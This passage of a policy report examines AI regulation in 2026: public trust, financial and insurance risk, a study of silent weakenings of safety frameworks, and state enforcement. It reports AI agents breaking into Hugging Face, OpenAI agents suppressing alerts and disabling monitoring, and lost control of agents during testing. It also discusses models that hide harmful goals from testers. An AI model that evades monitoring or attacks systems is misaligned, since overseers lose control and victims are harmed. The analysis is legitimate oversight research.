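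Four pieces of information helped most: a regulator's approval, high accuracy, checking by a doctor, and an explanation of what the device added to ordinary care. Each made patients 14.1 to 19.3% more likely to trust the device and 13.3 to 17.9% more likely to accept it. When patients rated labels one at a time, the same information multiplied the odds of greater trust and of intending to use the device by 1.47 to 1.73. If half of the patients would have intended to use the device without this information, an increase of that size in the odds would raise the share to between 60 and 63%.

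These are fairly large effects for a line on a label, but they may not carry over to the laws that AI companies now face. Patients read on the label that a regulator had cleared this particular device. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have a regulator clear their models. Zhu and colleagues found that information about safety management had less influence on patients. Amodei's proposal, under which officials could block a model, is closer to the approval that patients valued.

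Studies disagree on whether certification labels for AI increase trust. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one in which trust labels raised users' trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of an increase. One possible explanation is that a label helps most when people consider a system moderately trustworthy, and does little when they already trust or firmly distrust it. People's statements about certificates also don't reliably predict how they react to them. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites survey data in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called professional designations very important in choosing a financial adviser, but it also cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect.

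Disclosure can reduce trust. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw no label, some saw a plain notice that the chatbot was AI, and others saw a warning about the flattery or about its effects on users. The plain notice made no measurable difference. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the system's morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations. A drop of 0.18 would move a typical user from the 50th to about the 43rd percentile of the unlabelled group.

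The warnings hardly changed how much people followed the chatbot's advice. A disclosure rule could therefore make a company less popular without protecting its users much. This is the reverse of the symbolic reassurance that Murray Edelman described. Reports of dangerous test results might have a similar effect, although few members of the public read them.

Who asked for the law also matters. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults, found that 43% thought rules proposed by the industry mainly benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they protect the public. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), which summarises the same survey, reports that Americans trusted the government twice as much as Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe. A company that campaigns loudly for a law may therefore make the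 law less reassuring. In a British survey reported by Global Government Forum, 89% thought independent regulation of AI was important, but 84% worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment in seven countries in which people preferred public regulation of AI to self-regulation, and safety to innovation. Respondents chose between policy packages that differed in several respects at once, which allowed the researchers to estimate how much each feature affected their choices. A statute therefore probably starts with more public goodwill than a voluntary accord, though people who like the idea of a law may not feel safer once it exists.

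### Why comparing countries does not settle the question

The Manila Times (2026) reports much more enthusiasm for AI in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden than in the United States, where the public is sceptical. It cites the Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey by a public relations firm, in which at least half of respondents in each of those four countries trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% in the United States.

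These figures could mean that a trusted regulator makes people comfortable with AI or, as *Beyond the machine* suggests, that people who trust institutions and one another also tend to trust AI, however it is regulated. In the second case, a country could score high on all three kinds of trust without its AI rules having any effect.

Trust could also lead to regulation rather than result from it, because a government that people already trust may find it easier to pass an AI law. The pattern also does not closely match where AI is regulated. Sweden is covered by the EU's AI Act and India and Nigeria are not, but people in all three countries are keener on AI than people in the United States.

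### What people opposed in 2026

The opposition that regulation is supposed to calm came from several groups with different complaints. The most widespread complaint was about data centres. An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 American citizens, conducted between February and March 2026, found that 49% opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and the rest were neutral.

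In the November midterm elections, voters in ten states went against the industry on nearly all of 41 local data center measures, according to a CNBC count relayed in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Opposition had already disrupted projects. In September, Oracle invoked force majeure over a New Mexico campus meant to supply OpenAI with computing power. This contract term excuses a company when events outside its control prevent it from performing. Raimonde, in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*, attributes Oracle's difficulty to environmental groups and regulatory setbacks.

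Other opponents are concerned about chatbots. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different age groups.

A third complaint is that developers are building systems they may not be able to control. The July break-in at Hugging Face is an example, and most Americans polled by AP-NORC in September thought AI was developing too fast. The bill to ban superintelligence addresses this fear most directly.

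A law on catastrophic risk would probably calm only people who worry about catastrophic risk. It does nothing about household electricity bills or teenagers' conversations with chatbots. One frontier safety law is therefore unlikely to restore the industry's standing, even if it works exactly as companies intend.

### Whether opposition fell after new rules

Change Research, a polling company, happened to ask American voters about AI rules before and after California and New York enacted their laws. In March 2025 a majority of 2,299 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. In April 2026 a majority again chose stricter rules, this time even if China might take the lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* calls this "a consistent pattern".

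The White House Accord had no obvious calming effect either. The eight attorneys general sued OpenAI 15 days after the companies signed it, and voters rejected data centres five weeks after. Sanders and Casar had already introduced their ban.

This is evidence against a large, rapid calming effect, but it does not rule out a small one. Most people outside California and New York had little reason to notice those states' laws. Opposition might also have grown faster without the laws, as AI kept improving. If support for a ban rose by five points in California and by nine in similar states without a law, the law might have prevented a further four-point rise in California. Pollsters could look for this effect by asking the same questions in both kinds of state before and after a law takes effect.

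Some election results favoured the industry. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, lost his primary in June. Voters who object to AI in a poll may still choose a candidate for other reasons, so polls alone are limited evidence of the political danger to a company.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe the risks to their business in a prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, contained 93 pages of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Long lists are normal, and companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a risk's inclusion is weak evidence of how likely it is.

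Regulation might reduce several of the risks that Anthropic warned about: its models could cause catastrophic harm, people could sue it over harm its models caused, and other developers might not adopt similar safety measures. The last warning is close to the argument for a law that binds all developers.

But Anthropic also listed regulation itself as a risk, warning that rapidly changing laws create uncertainty about developing, releasing and selling AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports that the company also told investors that opponents of data centres had become better organised and that its own fame could draw their attention. Most of its data centres are in the United States, where a moratorium could stop construction, and it is expanding its computing abroad to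 reduce that risk.

In June, the government suddenly shut down two of Anthropic's models. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on such companies should have expected it, and that this reactive regulation would have a "chilling effect" on research. Clear rules would help, even if they were strict, because investors can hardly estimate what intervention would cost them when the government's power to intervene is undefined.

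The harm from a strict rule would depend on how long it interrupted a developer's growth. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, stopping all of its sales for 45 days, the length of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, would cost about $8 billion. The company had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive that loss fairly easily.

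A long halt to growth would be harder to survive. Anthropic owes about $450 billion under cloud computing agreements that last seven to ten years, and it cannot cancel most of them. Spread evenly, the payments would be $45 billion to $64 billion a year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, about $67 billion a year, they would take between two-thirds and nearly all of it. Mowshowitz puts the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

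Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in that quarter and is expected to keep growing. But the figures show how a waiting period or a pause could make a developer less secure financially while making its technology safer, because it would still have to pay for computing power while the release of the models meant to cover those bills was delayed. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as saying that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to achieve recursive self-improvement. A rule that slowed every developer equally would remove that fear, but it would not reduce the computing bills.

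### AI borrowing and the wider financial system

Some people who say that regulation prevents "collapse" mean a financial crash. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) warned that companies were financing AI in an "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" way. Financing is circular when, for instance, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. The supplier's sales look strong while the investment continues, but both companies suffer when it stops. The Bank thought such connections made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others.

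The biggest cloud computing companies will more than double their bond sales to pay for AI in 2026, to over $305 billion. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with investment-grade credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade. Shareholders are also exposed, since AI companies accounted for nearly three-quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026 by late October, as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports.

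In July the Bank of England estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could take up to 2.2 percentage points off British GDP, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns*. Share prices fell in the autumn as investors worried about AI companies' prospects, with major indices down around 4 to 6% over three months, but Reuters reported that the damage to other markets had been limited.

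Whether AI safety laws would make such a crash less likely depends on what causes it. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that the Bank said in July that investors' bets would pay off only if many customers adopted AI profitably, companies could build the infrastructure, and finance remained easy to get. A good safety law might increase adoption by making cautious customers, such as hospitals, more willing to buy. It would do little to get a power line approved, and nothing about a data centre operator that has borrowed too much. Excessive borrowing is a matter for bank supervisors and for the rules on what companies must tell their lenders.

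Safety laws could also protect the financial system from cyberattacks and breakdowns. The Bank of England warned that more capable AI agents, and recent failures to control them, had made both a more prominent threat to financial stability. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for greater international cooperation, including with China, to test new models before and after release. Testing that kept a dangerous hacking model off the market would protect banks and their customers, but it could also reduce AI developers' profits.

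### Why AI disasters are hard to insure

Insurance usually lets a company replace a small chance of a ruinous bill with a regular payment. Anthropic told investors that it may not be able to get adequate insurance. It wrote that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

Insurers lack expertise in AI partly because they have few past accidents from which to calculate a price. Regulation could help by requiring every developer to report incidents and undergo the same kind of audit. Insurers could then compare developers and charge careful ones less.

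Lack of capacity is harder to fix. Suppose an insurer sells policies to 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and the total won't vary much. Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance each year that a flaw in it hits them all at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred. An insurer with $1 billion in reserves could cover the unrelated losses but would go bankrupt after the shared one.

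A safety rule that halved the chance of the flaw would halve the average loss, but the bad year would still cost $10 billion and the insurer could not pay. Making the risk insurable would require limits on how much any one insurer covered, a much larger pool of money, or a government that agreed to pay losses above some amount.

### What share prices can show

If regulation makes AI companies more secure, their shares should rise when a law becomes more likely. Economists test claims of this kind with an event study, which compares a share's return around some news with the return it would normally have had. The difference is the abnormal return:

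abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average return when the market does not move. Suppose a share with a β of 1.5 and an α of zero rises by 8% on a day when the market rises by 1%. The market accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the rise, and the remaining 6.5 points are the abnormal return.

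*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies the method to releases of new AI models. Shares that usually move with the AI sector outperformed others around the releases, but a substantial part of their advantage built up gradually in weeks without a release. Regulatory news would probably be harder to study, because details of a bill emerge through leaks, drafts, committee votes and amendments, and investors have usually adjusted their expectations long before a governor signs it.

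The rise of about 8% in Anthropic's shares after Amodei announced the waiting period is an especially weak test. The company had filed its prospectus only five weeks earlier, so there was almost no trading history for estimating its normal return. It also announced a voluntary measure and a proposed law on the same day. A more useful study would compare several listed companies covered by a rule with similar ones it exempts, after an event that unexpectedly changed the rule's prospects, such as a surprise veto.

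### Protection by liability caps, subsidies and rescues

Governments can make AI companies more financially secure without making their products safer. They can limit what a company pays after an accident, as Congress did for nuclear power, or pay some of its costs, or save it from bankruptcy. People sometimes call all of these "regulation", but they protect investors in different ways, and different people pay for them.

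| Measure | How it makes the company more secure | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rule | Makes an accident less likely, if the rule works | The company, through compliance and delay |
| Liability cap | Limits what the company owes after an accident | Victims, or taxpayers if the state compensates them |
| Subsidy | Lowers the company's costs every year | Taxpayers |
| Rescue | Keeps the company going when it cannot pay its debts | Taxpayers |

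Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $20 billion of damage, and could pay the full amount. Its expected loss is $200 million a year. A safety rule that halves the chance of an accident reduces both the company's expected loss and the expected damage to $100 million. A liability cap of $5 billion would instead reduce the company's expected loss to $50 million, but the expected damage would still be $200 million, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $150 million.

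The cap also weakens the company's reason to take care, as having too few assets to pay damages does. A precaution that cost $80 million a year and halved the chance of an accident would save the company $100 million a year on average without the cap, but only $25 million with it. Investors might prefer the cap to the safety rule because it limits the company's losses without requiring it to prevent accidents, and the public should prefer the rule for the same reason.

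Bills often combine safety duties with protection from lawsuits. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in April paired safety reports with protection from lawsuits over the worst disasters. If a company's shares rose after such a bill passed, researchers could not tell whether investors expected fewer accidents or lower legal costs from accidents. They would need to compare the rise with the market's reaction to a bill containing only the safety duties.

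Lenders who expect the government to rescue a company and repay them will lend too cheaply and ask too few questions. They do not seem to be counting on a rescue for Anthropic. Its junior debt, which is repaid after its other debts if the company fails, yields around 8.5%, which suggests that lenders want to be paid for the risk of losing their money. Governments may also be less able to afford a rescue than they once were. The Bank of England noted that public debt was still rising relative to GDP around the world, leaving governments less able to respond to the next shock.

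## Whether existing AI rules have changed what developers do

By December 2026, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had been in force for sixteen months and California's SB 53 for eleven. The leading developers had published safety frameworks before either set of rules applied, so their compliance is weak evidence that the rules constrain them.

### When the law follows existing practice

SB 53 lets each company decide most of what it promises in its framework. Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers* contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, which would have made developers describe in detail when they would shut a model down completely. SB 53 has no shutdown requirement. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, also relies on frameworks that the companies write themselves.

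The duty to publish a framework obviously forces companies without one to act. A simple test of these rules would compare those companies with ones that already had a framework, but few companies large enough for the law to cover lacked one. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that published frameworks after the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot.

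The next best option is to compare early adopters with late ones. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and Meta in early 2025, and both issued major revisions in 2026, after SB 53 took effect. By Zhu's count, Meta added 57 commitments, strengthened 13, and weakened, removed or relocated 11. Anthropic added 26, strengthened 4, and weakened, removed or relocated 56. These counts fit the idea that the rules raise the standards of companies with thin frameworks while leaving the leaders room to loosen theirs. But two companies are far too few to establish that, and the counts treat every commitment as equally important. Meta, for example, replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models that its tests place in the high-risk category, which could matter more than dozens of additions.

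A legal minimum can also lead a company to weaken its commitments, as seems to have happened at Microsoft. The company used to promise that every six months it would explicitly discuss how to improve its framework. Since the framework's February 2026 version, it has promised to do so at least every twelve months, and its list of changes describes this as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the EU code both require a review at least once a year.

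### How Zhu measured unannounced changes

In a September 2026 study, Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, examined how much a reader could learn about a revision from the company's own account of it, such as a list of changes or a blog post. Zhu collected 43 framework versions from the twelve developers. Only seven developers had published more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions from those seven.

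A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a bad result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, for example, while renumbering a section is not. Zhu then checked each material change against the company's account. If a reader of the account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction, the change was announced. If the account named the commitment, or the type of commitment, without saying how it had changed, the change was partly announced. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two rates:

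strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI announced 18 of the 42 material changes in its second framework, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The unannounced share is 24% (10 of 42) on the lenient count, or 57% (24 of 42) on the strict count, which includes the partly announced changes. In one of the unannounced changes, OpenAI dropped a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing and left only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation. None of the twelve items in its list of changes mentions this.

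Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account of the revision. The other four all belonged to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. In the eight pairs with an account, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were not fully disclosed under the strict standard, and 118 (30%) were not fully disclosed under the lenient one.

Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This excludes 173 new commitments. If each of those counts as a strengthening, the share falls to about 48%. Neither percentage measures whether the frameworks became safer overall, because a company can add a trivial promise and remove an important one.

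Companies were also less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Under the strict standard, 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings were not fully disclosed. Under the lenient standard, the figures were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies mentioned the subject of weakened and strengthened commitments about equally often, but they were less likely to say that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger.

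### How reliable the coding is

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first coded all 710 commitments under written instructions, and Zhu then decided 244 of them individually. Claude coded the full set three more times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments on which any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. The re-examination and a later blind check cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate only moved from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore more robust than the lenient one, which depends heavily on where a reader draws the line between a vague mention and no mention.

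Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether the company had announced it. No other person coded the commitments independently, which Zhu considers the study's most serious limitation. Every AI coder was also made by one of the companies under study, which is awkward, although Zhu released the codes with the original wording so that anyone can check them.

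### Why the study cannot isolate the effect of the laws

Zhu also compared revisions completed before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 with those completed afterwards. The strict rate was 60% for the three earlier revisions and 67% for the five later ones. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Their combined rate rose from 61% to 63%.

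The comparison shows no sign that SB 53 made companies more open about revisions, but it would detect only a very large effect. The EU's duties began five months before the dividing date, and AI became much more capable over the same period. The study also includes no group of similar companies that the laws don't cover.

Even perfect compliance might not change the rate. SB 53 requires a company to justify a material modification to its framework, but a company could explain its reasons honestly without listing the individual changes. The EU code calls for a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, and a general description can satisfy that too. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. Anthropic has come closest to doing this voluntarily by publishing marked-up copies of five revisions, though not of its largest.

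xAI's revision of June 2026 is a more direct test of the law. It weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments and strengthened 10. In one case, xAI had said it would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below one in two, and it replaced this number with a general judgement about whether risks were acceptable. Zhu found no account of the revision, although SB 53 by then required a justification within 30 days of a material modification. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, which leaves "material modification" undefined. But if the duty to justify changes has any force, California's attorney general could reasonably ask xAI where its justification is.

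Documents also don't reliably show what companies do. A company might weaken a written promise while testing its models more carefully, or leave the promise in place and ignore it. Research inside companies could help show what they do in practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. It found that work on responsible AI had become more professional and routine, but that employees often still lacked the training and organisational support to do it well. The studies end in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so they provide a baseline for later research on the law.

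### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. Mowshowitz alleges that the company will make "one submission for the law and a different submission 'for real'" when it needs to.

Having two documents could matter because SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the law and to justify material changes to it. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped several promises, including one to pause training unilaterally if a model became too capable for its security measures. If the framework covered by SB 53 is the compliance document, Anthropic could drop that promise without changing the text that the state can enforce. It did explain the decision at length in a public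 post.

However, the compliance document seems to be more than a formality. In July 2026 Anthropic changed the document's threshold for automated AI research to match a change it had made to its Responsible Scaling Policy 16 days earlier. The company would have had little reason to keep the two consistent if it had written the document only for regulators.

Anthropic also moved its commitment on security audits from the policy to the compliance document, where a regulator may be able to enforce it. The policy had described the planned audits in some detail, including checks on a sample of controls and tests by well-known outside experts. The compliance document makes a weaker, vaguer promise that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

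Outsiders cannot fully check how the compliance document has changed. It lists the revisions made in each of its four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosted them.

### The enforcement record

New York's law has no enforcement record because it does not take effect until January 2027. Regulators in California and the EU have only recently gained the power to act, and there is no public record of a fine under either set of frontier rules.

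| Rule | Investigations and lawsuits | Fines | Public incident figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | One public allegation in February 2026; a later investigation of OpenAI led to a suit under other laws | None known | None before 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | None possible before January 2027 | None | None |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | None announced | None known; possible since August 2026 | None known |
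| EU duties for high-risk systems | None possible until the duties apply | None | None |

The first public claim that a company had violated SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk. Its framework called for special safeguards on such models in case they deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid their abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' policies, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported.

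OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model both posed a high cybersecurity risk and could work alone for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If regulators accept such readings, companies will largely decide what the law requires of them, much as employers did in Lauren Edelman's study of civil rights law. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

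The Midas Project could not sue OpenAI itself. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that private parties have no right to sue over a company's failure to comply, so enforcement depends on the attorney general. The state's Department of Justice sought $4.3 million to carry out the law, including around $250,000 a year for consultants, according to GovTech's *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs*.

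Nobody outside government can yet tell how many incidents companies have reported. The state must publish a yearly summary without companies' names, but only from 1 January 2027, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. Reports may also miss serious events, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights, counts only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

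The July break-in at Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, but nobody was hurt. OpenAI might therefore have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company. A discovery OpenAI disclosed in October looks closer to the definition of a reportable incident, because agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

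Large developers must also send the state a summary, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what companies must disclose about internal use. They suggest that companies report how long models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training system a person reviews. Without such details, a company could file every summary on time while telling officials very little.

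A regulator would struggle to check some safety claims even with a detailed report. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that SB 53 kept SB 1047's concern with catastrophic risk but dropped its requirement for outside parties to judge a model's safety. They add that outside testers mostly see what a model does, and a model that hides a harmful goal during a test can behave exactly like one without such a goal. Telling them apart may require access to the model's internal workings, which independent testers do not usually get.

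### Postponed duties and withheld products in Europe

The EU has delayed part of its AI Act, which places heavier duties on AI for sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants. These "high-risk" duties were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The duties for general-purpose AI, which apply to frontier developers, stayed in force. The amendment therefore mostly helps companies that build or use AI for particular tasks, though a frontier developer may also gain if its customers face lower costs.

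The same amendment banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that the ban had begun to apply. Its effect should be easier to observe than that of a safety framework, because researchers can check whether the apps are still available.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have withheld or delayed a model because of SB 53. In Europe, privacy law has changed developers' behaviour more visibly than AI law has. In 2023, before the AI Act became law, Italy's data protection authority intervened against ChatGPT under general privacy law. OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about four weeks and added an age check before restoring it.

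### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The most serious state action so far against a frontier developer's testing also relies on general law. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) reports that fifteen states had demanded answers from OpenAI within two weeks of its disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and then served a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November.

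The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses it of refusing to provide details.

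OpenAI disputes this account. A spokesperson said California's lawsuit singled the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also said it had published technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general's office.

The older laws may have appealed to Bonta because they offer stronger remedies than SB 53's fines. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). The total would be $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users.

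The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because California's unfair competition law allows claims based on breaches of other statutes. But if Bonta wins on nuisance or deception alone, the case will support the argument that general law can restrain AI developers without a statute written for AI. It would also show one weakness of relying on general law, because the state sued only after the attack.

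The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was strengthening controls on its agents, isolating its test environments better and spending much more on stopping misbehaviour quickly. The threat of legal action may have contributed to these changes, but OpenAI would have had reason to make them anyway, because its agents had just attacked another business.

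On 12 November a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to stop further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A win would restrict developers far more than SB 53 does, but so far the companies have only had to defend themselves.

### Federal agreements and requests

Without a statute, the White House has obtained commitments from developers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies in the September accord had until 31 December 2026 to form safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know all the standards.

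The accord goes further than California's SB 53 on outside audits, which the law does not require. The accord has no penalties, but a company that missed a public deadline would risk angering an administration that had already shown it could shut down a model. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to admit outside evaluators when they signed, so the accord may change less for them than for the other four companies, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

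A government request can also meet resistance. In early December the *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the United States, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) adds that the agency wanted a small team working with NSA staff to do any further research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

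The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), issued on 5 December, did not announce a pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks. They may have done this partly to satisfy the agency, but they did less than it had reportedly asked for.

### Approvals in China and controls on exports

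China's requirement that developers get approval before release has affected when products reach the public. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after officials had approved it and two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Baidu may have spent part of that time improving the product, but unlike an American developer, it could not release the chatbot without approval.

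American export controls have had the most abrupt effect on a frontier developer. Anthropic clearly would not have withdrawn its two models in June without the White House's order, so the order passes the repeal test, unlike SB 53's publication duty.

Export controls on advanced chips limit the computing power that Chinese developers can buy, but do not regulate how they train or test models. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he now believed that people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Smuggling shows that some chips get past the controls, but it also suggests that the controls restrict legal supply, because buyers would not pay smugglers for chips they could get legally.

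Chip controls are one of the clearest cases of rules that both constrain and stabilise, though not for the same companies. They constrain Chinese developers and reduce Nvidia's potential sales, while protecting American developers from foreign competition.

### Delays that no law required

Developers have chosen to delay work for longer than SB 53 is known to have delayed it. For example, Anthropic postponed training by at least six weeks, and OpenAI paused for a few weeks.

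Such a delay can cost a developer far more than breaking California's SB 53, which carries a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion in revenue every six weeks. If its next model would have raised revenue by 5%, a six-week delay would cost the company about $390 million in lost revenue.

Some pauses slow development more than others. In September, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that Anthropic had suspended outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own tests. It had also paused, for several weeks, some of its riskier training environments, in which models learn by trial and error. Pausing training could slow a model's progress, whereas suspending tests might only reduce what the company knows about the model.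 At that time, no company calling for restraint had named a future model it would delay.

The law didn't require these pauses, but the companies made them under growing legal pressure. Bonta had said in September that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *Rob Bonta*, and several bills were before Congress by then. Deng and colleagues suggest that the expectation of regulation can lead companies to expand their work on responsible AI before a law exists. A proposed law might therefore change conduct before a statute requires it. Someone who then applied the repeal test to the statute would wrongly conclude that regulation had made no difference.

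If Congress drops its bills, Anthropic's 14-day wait would help show whether the company was acting on its own judgement or responding to the threat of a law. Its own judgement is the better explanation if it keeps waiting while its competitors do not. If it stops waiting, the threat was probably a major reason for the wait.

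## Industries that regulation did restrain

The laws on frontier AI are too recent to show how far a state can hold back an industry whose companies want to grow, but some older industries have decades of records. This section covers industries in which total output, a product or a practice declined and a rule explains a substantial part of the decline. This standard is stricter than the repeal test, because a binding rule may change only a small part of what a company does.

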